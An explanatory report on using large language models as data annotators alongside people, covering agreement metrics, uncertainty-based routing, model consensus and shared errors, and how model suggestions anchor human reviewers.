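# Using large language models to label data alongside human annotators: benefits, social biases and limits in low-resource languages

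## What data annotation is and how language models came to do it

Data annotation means labeling pieces of data according to written guidelines, such as marking a comment as hateful or not, a name in a news story as a person or a place, or a translation as good or bad. Much of the software that filters and sorts text was trained on labels like these, and until recently people supplied nearly all of them. Students, specialists and crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks over the internet) read the items one at a time and picked an answer from a list. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have given a growing share of this work to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can follow instructions in ordinary language. The model receives the guidelines and an item and returns a label, often for a fraction of a cent.

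At that price, researchers can label text that nobody would have paid a person to read. Whether the labels are as trustworthy as a careful person's depends on the task, who the text is about and what language it is in.

### One comment, from guideline to gold set

Suppose a research team wants to know how much hate speech appears in comment threads like the one under a news report that a town will house two hundred refugees, where one comment reads "There goes the neighbourhood." The team first writes a guideline that defines hate speech (for example, as an attack on people for their origin, religion, sex or disability), lists the permitted labels and gives examples for awkward cases. A few people try the guideline on a small batch of comments and discuss their disagreements, and the team rewrites the parts they interpreted differently. Two annotators then label every comment without seeing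 each other's answers. This report calls their answers human labels, and calls a language model's answers to the same task model labels.

The two annotators disagree about this comment. One ticks "hateful" because the remark treats refugees as a blight on the town. The other ticks "not hateful" because the phrase is a stock joke, names nobody, and may even be mocking people who talk that way. The team needs some way to settle the disagreement. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an audit of how language-technology papers report their human annotation, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had the annotators discuss each disagreement and brought in a third person if they still disagreed. For *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) had three research assistants label each tweet and an expert resolve the disputes. Suppose that here a third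 reader sides with "hateful". The comment then goes into the gold set, the carefully made human labels against which the team will judge all other labels. Unless someone keeps the original answers, the gold set won't show that the annotators disagreed.

Gold sets are usually small because they are expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues built one that covers 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers and cost an estimated €6,300 in staff time. Teams can save money by hiring crowd workers instead of specialists, but *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* suggests that this depends on how explicitly the text states the answer. A non-expert can find the cause of a disease in a medical note that contains the words "because of", but the team may need a doctor if the annotator has to infer the cause.

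How much damage labelling mistakes do depends on what the labels are for. One main use is training a classifier, a smaller model that learns from a few thousand labelled comments and then labels the millions that nobody will read. A classifier can tolerate a fair number of scattered mistakes. Another is measuring something about society, such as whether hateful comments doubled after an announcement. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) collected recent papers from leading journals in which researchers had a language model produce numbers or categories of this sort. Because the count itself is the finding in such studies, mistakes that lean in one direction directly distort the published result.

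The remaining purpose of annotation is to evaluate AI systems. Labels serve as the answer key for a test, or annotators rate what a system wrote. Increasingly, the rater is also a model. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, examined 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and recorded, among other things, which ones use a language model as a judge. Three language models labeled the papers, and the researchers took the majority vote and checked the results against human labels, using a gold set of 110 papers.

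### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is simply error. An annotator gets tired and clicks the wrong box, or never opens the news report and so misses who the new neighbours are. Better training and a second check will remove most of these errors.

Neither would remove the split over "There goes the neighbourhood", because both annotators read the comment and the guideline properly and the comment allows either answer. An adjudicator can correct a wrong click, but ruling on this comment means making a choice, and a different adjudicator could make the opposite one with equally good reasons. Annotators' own social background plays a part in such choices.

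Annotators can disagree even on dry material. The twelve annotators in the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues were all academics reading academic papers. They agreed closely on facts that a paper states outright, such as the pay of the annotators it describes, and much less on points that a reader has to infer, such as how expert those annotators were. Vague source texts caused most of the disagreement. A low agreement figure can therefore result from careless annotators, a poor guideline or an ambiguous text, and you can't tell which from the figure alone.

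### Measuring agreement: kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way. It overstates how consistent they are, because two people choosing labels at random would also agree fairly often.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both say "hateful" to 20 and "not hateful" to 60, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. Raw agreement is 80%. Each annotator has said "hateful" 30 times and "not hateful" 70 times. If they had dealt out those labels blindly, both would have landed on "hateful" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and on "not hateful" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining distance the annotators covered:

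kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck, so an impressive-looking 80% turns out to be about halfway.

The gap widens when a label is rare. If both annotators label 90 comments "not hateful" and disagree on the other ten, with each calling five of them hateful, raw agreement rises to 90%. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa falls just below zero. This low score is appropriate because the annotators never agreed that a comment was hateful.

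Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. By convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. The research assistants of Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues reached 0.86 when labelling whether tweets were political. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report 79.2% raw agreement and an average alpha of 0.585. They call that decent, though it is below 0.667, and attribute part of the gap to categories in which nearly every paper gets the same answer.

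More categories, used more evenly, have the opposite effect. Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026), in *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, had a language model sort a planning system's failures into six types and asked people to check the results. The checkers confirmed 104 of 117 labels, or 88.9%, for a kappa of 0.86. With six types in play, luck accounts for only about a fifth of the matches, so the correction takes little away. (The checkers had the model's answer in front of them, which probably helped.)

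### Scoring labels against a gold set: F1

Kappa and alpha compare annotators with each other. People often score a single labeller against a gold set using accuracy, the share of labels that match. Accuracy has the same weakness for rare labels. If 50 of the 1,000 comments in a gold set are hateful, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate but misses every hateful comment.

F1 fixes this by combining two shares. Say a model flags 60 of the 1,000 comments, and 40 of those are hateful according to the gold set. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are right, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of hateful comments that it found, is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

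F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The same model is 97% accurate, which sounds much better. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 for the harmless comments is 0.98 here, so macro-F1 is about 0.86. When a study reports only one number, it matters a lot which measure it is.

### How language models took up the work

The reasons for wanting a substitute for human annotators were long-standing. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes manual annotation at scale as costly, slow, and inconsistent from one annotator to the next. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) appeared around the time ChatGPT came out, and the study that made the idea of annotating with language models famous followed a few months later.

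*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, using 6,183 tweets and news articles, many of them about how platforms moderate content. Trained research assistants had already labelled the texts for relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT and the crowd workers received the same written instructions. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd price.

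Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed, which excluded texts like the neighbourhood comment. ChatGPT also beat the trained annotators on agreement, by 97% to 79% at the less random of its two settings, but this compared two runs of the same model, so a repeated mistake counted as agreement. The crowd workers were a weak benchmark, since two of them gave the same label only 56% of the time. Even on the simple question of whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% depending on the dataset. The study showed that a 2023 model could beat cheap human labels in English, but not that it could replace trained annotators.

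Researchers quickly took up the practice anyway. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in March 2025 for work on language models as annotators in social science. From 1,592 results, they kept 93 papers that either tested models on such tasks or gave advice about using them. Of these, 85 recommended labelling with models, some only under certain conditions, and 8 advised against it. Forty-eight of the 85 did not address validation, which means checking a model's labels for the study at hand. Only four of the 93 mentioned the risk that wrong labels could lead to false statistical conclusions, which Baumann and colleagues went on to measure.

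These figures cover only part of the literature, because the search required the word "benchmark" or "outperform" and the team dropped 1,030 papers with fewer than three citations a year. Sceptical papers that drew little attention would be missing. Still, people copy the papers that get cited, and more than half of the favourable ones left out the check.

About three quarters of the 93 papers looked only at English text, so they could not show how well models annotate low-resource languages. *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on building language datasets, lists weak results in low-resource settings among the main limits of model annotation, along with social bias and the cost of computing.

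### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Researchers use the term more loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that research papers have applied it or a similar term to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 based on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for each. Nearly three quarters score below 10, and only 2.4% score above 50.

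The shortage of text is easiest to see in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. Pahuja and colleagues list language shares from a 2026 crawl, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) gives the Persian figure for the same crawl.

| Language | Share of pages | Pages per million |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | 405,782 |
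| Russian | 6.82% | 68,217 |
| German | 5.99% | 59,862 |
| Persian | 0.70% | 7,039 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 6,548 |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 2,223 |
| Bengali | 0.11% | 1,096 |
| Swahili | 0.0117% | 117 |
| Yoruba | 0.0016% | 16 |
| Igbo | 0.0012% | 12 |

There are more than 30,000 English pages for every page in Igbo, a gap far too large to be explained by numbers of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages' shares of pages with their shares of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, and German has 5.7% and 1.6%, but Arabic has 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers.

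The shares are approximate, especially at the bottom of the table. Common Crawl counts each page once, under its main language, regardless of length. Its detection software recognises 160 languages, so pages in the thousands of others are mislabelled or left unlabelled. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, warns that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The crawl is also only a sample of the web, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. These problems are far too small to explain a gap of four orders of magnitude.

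A language can also have plenty of text but too little labelled data. Persian ranks among the twenty or so most common languages on the web, and one Persian collection alone holds 72.9 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Mortazavi and colleagues therefore call Persian "annotation-scarce" rather than low-resource. It has plenty of labelled data for grammar and for names in the news, but much less for specialist fields or for varieties other than standard Iranian Persian. A model may well have been trained on enough Persian to label medical notes, but nobody can measure how accurate its labels are without a gold set of such notes.

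## How a model produces a label and how items are divided between model and people

To get model labels for the comments under the refugee story, the team writes a short program that sends the model the guideline with one comment at a time. This text is the prompt. The model receives no other information, such as the previous comment or a colleague's advice on what counts as an attack.

### From guideline to label

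In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models label texts for 14 political science tasks. Every prompt had the same seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its texts, definitions of the categories, rules for classifying, the exact wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. Explicit rules improved the models' agreement with human annotators far more than elements such as the role did.

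For one task, the researchers rewrote a vague guideline, adding rules on what to include and exclude and advice for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the human coders. Two small models from 2024 got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. For the refugee thread, a useful rule might be to count a remark as an attack if it treats a group's arrival as damage to the town, even as a joke. In principle, "There goes the neighbourhood" would then count as an attack.

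The team can also put a few labelled comments into the prompt as examples. These help most with distinctions that are easier to show than to define, but the program has to resend them with every comment, and the team pays for the extra text.

The last part of the prompt specifies the answer's format so that a program can read it. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had models copy entries from scanned French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into a table. The prompt specifies five tab-separated columns (name, year, notes, address, consultation hours), includes sample rows, and requires empty cells where the print is illegible. For simple labels, many teams ask for JSON, a standard data format in which each value has a name, such as "label": "hateful".

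Models don't always return a valid label in the requested format. MEGAnno+, an annotation tool from Megagon Labs, distinguishes formatting errors, where the reply doesn't follow the requested layout, from label errors, where the model misspells a label or makes up a new one. The program that reads the reply can also misread it. A search for "positive" will find that word inside "very positive", so the program used in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) looks for the longest label first. Such failures have become rare. In Cook and Song's tests, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 gave an unusable answer 0.22% of the time and the largest 0.01%.

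A team that runs the model on its own computers can rule out invalid labels by blocking, at each step, every word fragment that doesn't lead to a permitted label. But the model must then pick a label even when it gives all of them a very low probability. Replacing the labels with single letters makes this faster, but it lowered the accuracy of Cook and Song's models by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

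Omissions are harder to notice because the remaining output looks normal. Yi told the models not to miss any doctors, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still left one out. When a model labels every word of a sentence, as when marking names, one skipped word can shift all the later labels by one place. The program should at least count the results the model returns.

### Estimating how sure the model is

A valid label can still be wrong, and the team doesn't have the resources to check every label, so it needs some indication of which labels are likely to be wrong.

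The most direct sign of a model's uncertainty is the probability it gives its label. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "hateful" gets 0.55 and "not" gets 0.44, the model came close to giving the other answer. When a label has several tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) combines their probabilities with the geometric mean, so that a label doesn't look doubtful just because it is long. In a variant called P(True), the program shows the model its own label, asks whether the label is correct, and takes the probability of the answer "True".

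Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, so the team has to estimate the model's confidence from the text of its replies. The team can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. The team can also see how often the answer changes when it sends the same prompt several times with some randomness switched on, or when it asks the same question in different words.

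Repeated answers need condensing into one number, and the usual choice is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers that give a particular label, and the sum runs over the labels. Suppose the program sends the model the same comment ten times. If five answers are "hateful" and five "not hateful", then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69, the highest value possible with two labels. If nine answers agree and one differs, H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. If all ten answers agree, H = 0.

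Cook and Song tested how well all of these signals except varied prompts pick out wrong labels, using open models and five English labelling tasks with between 3 and 151 labels. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. Token probabilities reached about 0.76 and P(True) 0.74. Stated confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the format, and ten repeated samples scored only 0.57.

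When the models stated their confidence by choosing one of five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", their average confidence came closest to their actual accuracy. But that is of little use to a team that only wants to rank labels by how likely they are to be correct, and the five phrases ranked them poorly.

Repeated sampling does badly because models tend to repeat themselves, so a consistent answer is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at graduate-level science questions that students had put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fifty times each. In 77% of cases, at least four fifths of the answers were the same, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The questions were very hard and the model is no longer recent, so 48% is not a reasonable estimate of the error rate for labelling comments. The ranking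 of the signals isn't settled either. On 50 of the questions, repeated sampling tracked correctness slightly better than P(True) or stated confidence, but the sample was too small to separate them.

A high entropy may mean that the model cannot label the comment reliably, or that the comment, like the one about the neighbourhood, allows either answer. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, small changes to the prompt altered the label more often on texts the human coders disagreed on. When a comment allows either answer, the team would do better to ask several people or revise the guideline than to collect one more label.

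### Sending the least certain items to people

In routing by uncertainty, the model labels every item, a program uses these signals to sort the items from most to least uncertain, and people label those at the top of the list.

*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early method for dividing items between a model and people. It asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about each item in seven ways, including a plain instruction, a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false question and a leading question such as "I think these two sentences mean the same. Do you agree?" It then computed the entropy of the seven answers. Items with low entropy, where the answers mostly agreed, kept the model's majority answer, and people labeled the rest. To evaluate the combined labels, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on them and measured its macro-F1.

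On news topics, the classifier scored 88.2 when the model labelled the 40% of items routed to it, the same as with human labels only. It scored 85.8 when the 40% were selected at random. On a task about whether two sentences mean the same, giving the model 60% of the items lowered the score by nearly 7 points with routing and 13 with random selection. For tweets about abortion, giving the model even the easiest 20% lowered the score from 60.2 to 58.2. Routing usually did better than random selection, though on one task it did slightly worse at 60%.

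Li and colleagues varied their prompts because repeating a single prompt gave most items an entropy of exactly zero, so entropy could not be used to sort them. The model's stated confidence also varied too little to sort the news items well, since 94% of them scored between 0.8 and 1. On the sentence pairs, labels with higher stated confidence matched the gold labels less often.

The arithmetic of routing is the same for current models as it was for GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. Suppose a team has 10,000 comments and a model that labels 90% of them correctly, leaving 1,000 errors. The team sends the 2,000 comments the model is least certain about to people, who mislabel 5% of them, or 100. The number of wrong labels in the final dataset then depends on how many of the model's 1,000 errors were among those 2,000 comments.

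| Uncertainty signal | Model's errors that reach people | Wrong labels at the end | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out most errors | 80% | 200 + 100 | 3% |
| Token probability (AUROC 0.76) | about 50% | 500 + 100 | 6% |
| Stated confidence (0.66) | about 37% | 630 + 100 | 7% |
| Ten samples (0.57) | about 27% | 730 + 100 | 8% |
| Tells nothing | 20% | 800 + 100 | 9% |

The three middle rows convert Cook and Song's scores into errors caught. They are rough because they assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong labels form two bell curves of equal width. Even so, a good current signal would give an error rate of 6%, twice the 3% that a team might hope for. The calculation also assumes that annotators get only 5% of the comments they review wrong, which is optimistic because comments that confuse a model are often hard for humans as well. If they get 15% wrong, the best-case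 error rate rises from 3% to 5%.

The 200 errors that remain in the best case are not a random remnant. They are the ones about which the model was confident. Say it treats every variation on "There goes the neighbourhood" as a harmless joke, whichever way the program asks. The entropy is zero, so these comments are the last ones that a person would ever see. If 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are hateful and all 200 leftover errors are hateful comments labelled harmless, the team's count will be a fifth too low, even though 97% of its labels are right. (The annotators' 100 errors matter less here, provided they fall in both directions.)

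### Training a verifier

One response is to collect more evidence about each label. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had the model explain each label it gave. A separately trained verifier model then scored every label, and people relabelled the items whose labels scored lowest.

Megagon Labs reports that the verifier used 150 measurements. Seventy described the text, such as how readable it was. Seven described the label, including its token probability and entropy. The other 73 described the explanation, such as whether it contained enough to justify the label. The verifier found wrong labels more reliably than token probability alone did, so the text and the explanation carry some information that the model's confidence lacks.

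To train the verifier, the team needs labels that it already knows to be right or wrong. The method's advantage also comes from these labels, because they show the verifier where the model makes mistakes. For example, training on a few dozen jokes about neighbourhoods that the model mislabelled can teach the verifier to give lower scores to the model's labels for such jokes. Without any of these examples, the verifier will give a high score to a confident label with a fluent explanation, even when the label is wrong.

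### Comparing independent models

Another approach compares the outputs of two models instead of relying on confidence. In Yi's method, two models separately read the same directory page. If they produce the same text for a field, such as an address, the program accepts it. If they differ, a person checks both versions against the scan and decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer resolves any differences between the two results. Yi argues that this method also reduces anchoring, the tendency to favor a suggestion already seen, because the person sees two different answers instead of one.

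On a test page with 380 fields, the first person corrected 70, the second 100 and the final reviewer 16. The share of wrong words fell from 4–14% for single models to 0.3%. Yi then applied the method to a larger sample, in which each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of fields. That figure is somewhat inflated, since Yi had first discarded 150 of the 210 columns of print, partly because the models agreed too little on them. Before that step, agreement was between 75% and 80%.

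Two errors survived on the test page. In one case, the printer had split the name Taibout across two lines with a hyphen, and three of the four models read it as "Taitbout". Both models in the first pair made this mistake, so the program accepted the name. In the second pair, one model misread the name differently, and the person reviewing the disagreement chose "Taitbout". The results from the two pairs then matched, so the error never reached the final reviewer. To look for similar cases, Yi had a person check 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed in the larger sample, and the person found no errors. This is reassuring, but a true error rate of up to about 5% could still produce no errors in a sample of 60.

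Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, used three models to classify 2,770 pieces of computer code. A person stepped in when the models disagreed, or when only two of them agreed and their confidence was below 0.8. The results show what happens as a task gets harder:

| Task | Items people reviewed | Errors among labels accepted without review |
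|---|---|---|
| Is this JavaScript? | 0% | 0.9% |
| Is this web development? | 7% | 4.8% |
| Which of five categories? | 33% | 8.5% |
| Propose a new category | 67% | 16.4% |

On the harder tasks, people had far more labels to review, and the labels accepted without review because the models agreed were also more often wrong. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, since the developers who made the gold set were free to use AI tools.

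The second reader can also be a person. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what a text reveals about its speaker, an expert relabelled the items on which human annotators and a model disagreed. On these items the annotators had rarely added a wrong label, but for most attributes they had missed about half of the right ones. For example, the model recognised that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggests a vegetarian speaker, but the annotators missed it. Combining people and models works well because they are likely to fail on different items, since people get bored and models misread jokes. However, it is expensive because people still have to label every item.

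### When models share a mistake

Yi's method depends on the two models making their mistakes independently. If one is wrong on 10% of items and the other on 5%, independence means that both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With the same two error rates, the share of items on which both models are wrong rises with the correlation, from 0.5% to 5%. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. With that correlation, the formula gives 2.1%, four times the share for independent errors. Comparing the two models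 would then expose 57% of the better model's errors, instead of the 90% it would expose if the errors were independent.

With two labels, such as "hateful" and "not hateful", two models that are both wrong always agree. Adding labels should make this less common, because models can then be wrong in different ways, but they still often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but comparing their labels will miss a larger proportion of those mistakes.

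Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but wrong answers sometimes got more votes. Choosing models from different developers is sensible but achieves little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with small classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both classifiers accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

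Most of this evidence comes from factual statements and exam questions, which often include a wrong answer designed to be tempting. Results from labelling tasks are more favourable to models but support the same conclusion. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared the majority votes of models and people on harmful posts about US elections. The two matched well for clearly defined categories and less well for satire, the category closest to "There goes the neighbourhood".

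Disagreement between models is still useful for finding difficult texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when all 13 models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where their three human coders were unanimous and about 0.25 where the coders were split. A team can use these disagreements to find the gaps in its guideline. Agreement between models is much less informative, because they also agree when they have all learned the same wrong reading.

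### Active learning

Active learning, which is much older than language models, selects the items whose labels would be most useful for training a classifier, whereas the designs described so far are meant to find labels that are likely to be wrong. An annotator labels a small starting set, and the team trains a classifier on it. The classifier scores all the unlabelled items, and a selection rule picks a batch for the annotator to label next. The team retrains the classifier with the new labels and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out or accuracy stops improving.

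*Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) lists several selection rules. The simplest, least confidence, picks the item whose most probable label has the lowest probability. Breaking ties picks the item with the smallest gap in probability between its two most probable labels. If a classifier gives three possible labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for one comment and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for another, least confidence picks the first comment and breaking ties picks the second.

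The annotator in this cycle used to be a person. Using a language model instead makes each round fast and cheap, but it weakens the case for active learning, which is meant to reduce the number of expensive labels a team needs. When each label costs a fraction of a cent, the team might as well have the model label everything. The selection rule also picks items that are difficult for the classifier, and these may well be difficult for the language model too. A team can combine active learning with model labeling by having the language model label the selected items and sending those with low-confidence labels to people.

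That still doesn't catch confident mistakes, which can do lasting damage here. If the model wrongly labels the first few neighbourhood jokes as harmless, the classifier learns to label such jokes the same way. Once it becomes confident about them, the selection rule stops picking them. A person will then see one only if the team also checks some comments at random, regardless of how confident the model and the classifier are.

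## What happens when people review a model's labels

When a comment does reach a person, the team has to decide whether to show the model's label alongside it. In pre-annotation, the reviewer sees the label first, then accepts or changes it. This should be faster than labelling from scratch, because confirming a correct label takes one click. But it also makes the reviewer's judgement less independent. A reviewer who sees "not hateful" next to "There goes the neighbourhood" will probably read the comment as a joke and accept the label, even though they might have chosen "hateful" without it.

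According to *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), an experiment with student annotators, people who receive a suggested label decide differently from those who don't and tend to accept the suggestion. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. If several reviewers see the same suggested label, they may all lean toward it. Their agreement then looks like confirmation of the label, although it is partly due to the model's suggestion.

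### An experiment with crowd workers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions change the labels people choose. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected about 7,000 annotations from crowd workers (350 according to the published abstract, 410 according to the preprint). The workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

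One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 under each quote, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested themes already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the second group's setup with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 quotes from Boston.

| New York quotes, suggestions from GPT-4 | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
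|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Workers who saw the suggestions took longer in every version of the experiment, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. In most versions, they also reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who didn't see suggestions, so they had not just stopped reading. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

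The last row of the table matters most for anyone building a gold set. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its F1 rose by 0.32 because the labels it was scored against had become more like its own. Llama's score similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had reviewed Llama's suggestions. A team that has people approve a model's labels and then tests the model against them will therefore overestimate its accuracy, perhaps by a lot.

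The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions, appearing in 4 of the 200 quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions, it appeared in 19 and tied for second.

The reviewed labels were not necessarily worse. A person with 20 boxes to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The workers' unassisted labels were also an unreliable standard, since agreement between workers was low to medium. But Schroeder and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and the unassisted workers rarely matched on some themes, such as health education, where F1 was 0.20. They suggest that the model may have used a different definition of the category. If so, the reviewers adopted the model's definition, and the label no longer measures what the team intended.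 Deciding between these explanations would require reference labels from careful people who had seen no suggestions.

### Where suggestions helped

Specialists have had better results. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the experts behind the Global Terrorism Database in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*. These experts read news reports about an attack and record nine facts, including the country, the weapon and the number of people killed. They needed 25% less time when they could see a model's answers. They used those answers about 60% of the time overall, from 92% for the country down to 40% for the exact location.

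Experts who worked without suggestions still gave the same answer as the model more than 55% of the time, so seeing the model's answers seems to have raised agreement by only a few percentage points, compared with more than 40 for the crowd workers. The comparison is rough because Gu and colleagues counted the two figures differently, but the gap between the studies is large. The experts also needed to check the suggestions, because when the news reports didn't contain a fact, most of the models tested recognised this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up an answer.

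Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the largest time saving, in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*. Children and adults had told 414 short stories based on pictures, and annotators had to mark which of 17 story elements each one contained. The distinctions between elements are subtle. In a story about a dog and some sausages, "wanted to eat" is a goal, "was grabbing" an attempt and "ate" an outcome. DeepSeek-R1 labelled all the stories in about three hours, and people then spent about 21 hours checking the labels. Zhao and colleagues estimate that labelling by hand would have taken 69 hours, at ten minutes a story, which makes the saving 65%.

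That figure relies on an estimate of the manual annotation time, and it doesn't measure how good the checking was. Before any review, the model's kappa with human annotators was 0.79 on a sample of 64 stories, compared with 0.87 between two people. At three minutes per story, a reviewer has about ten seconds per element, including the time to read the story. This may be enough to catch the model's mistakes, or reviewers may be accepting most labels without checking them closely.

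Two studies of translation quality did check the result. In these studies, a model marks likely errors in a machine translation before professional translators mark the errors themselves. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) reports that this cut the time per passage from 58 to 52 seconds. It also reports a fall from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error, but this overstates the gain because the assisted translators ended up with more than three times as many marked errors, most of which the model had supplied. The translators also gave each passage an overall score, and the assisted scores matched existing expert ratings slightly better than the unassisted ones did.

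In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had translators correct error markings from a model, a colleague or themselves, without telling them which. Starting from a model's markings saved 12% of the time for Chinese–English but only 2% for English–German. It also improved the labels, judging by their agreement with those of other translators who had reviewed purely human markings. The translators deleted or changed about half of the model's markings and added roughly two new ones for each one it had supplied. They also added 30% to 41% more markings when they reviewed their own earlier work, so part of the benefit of reviewing comes from taking a second look.

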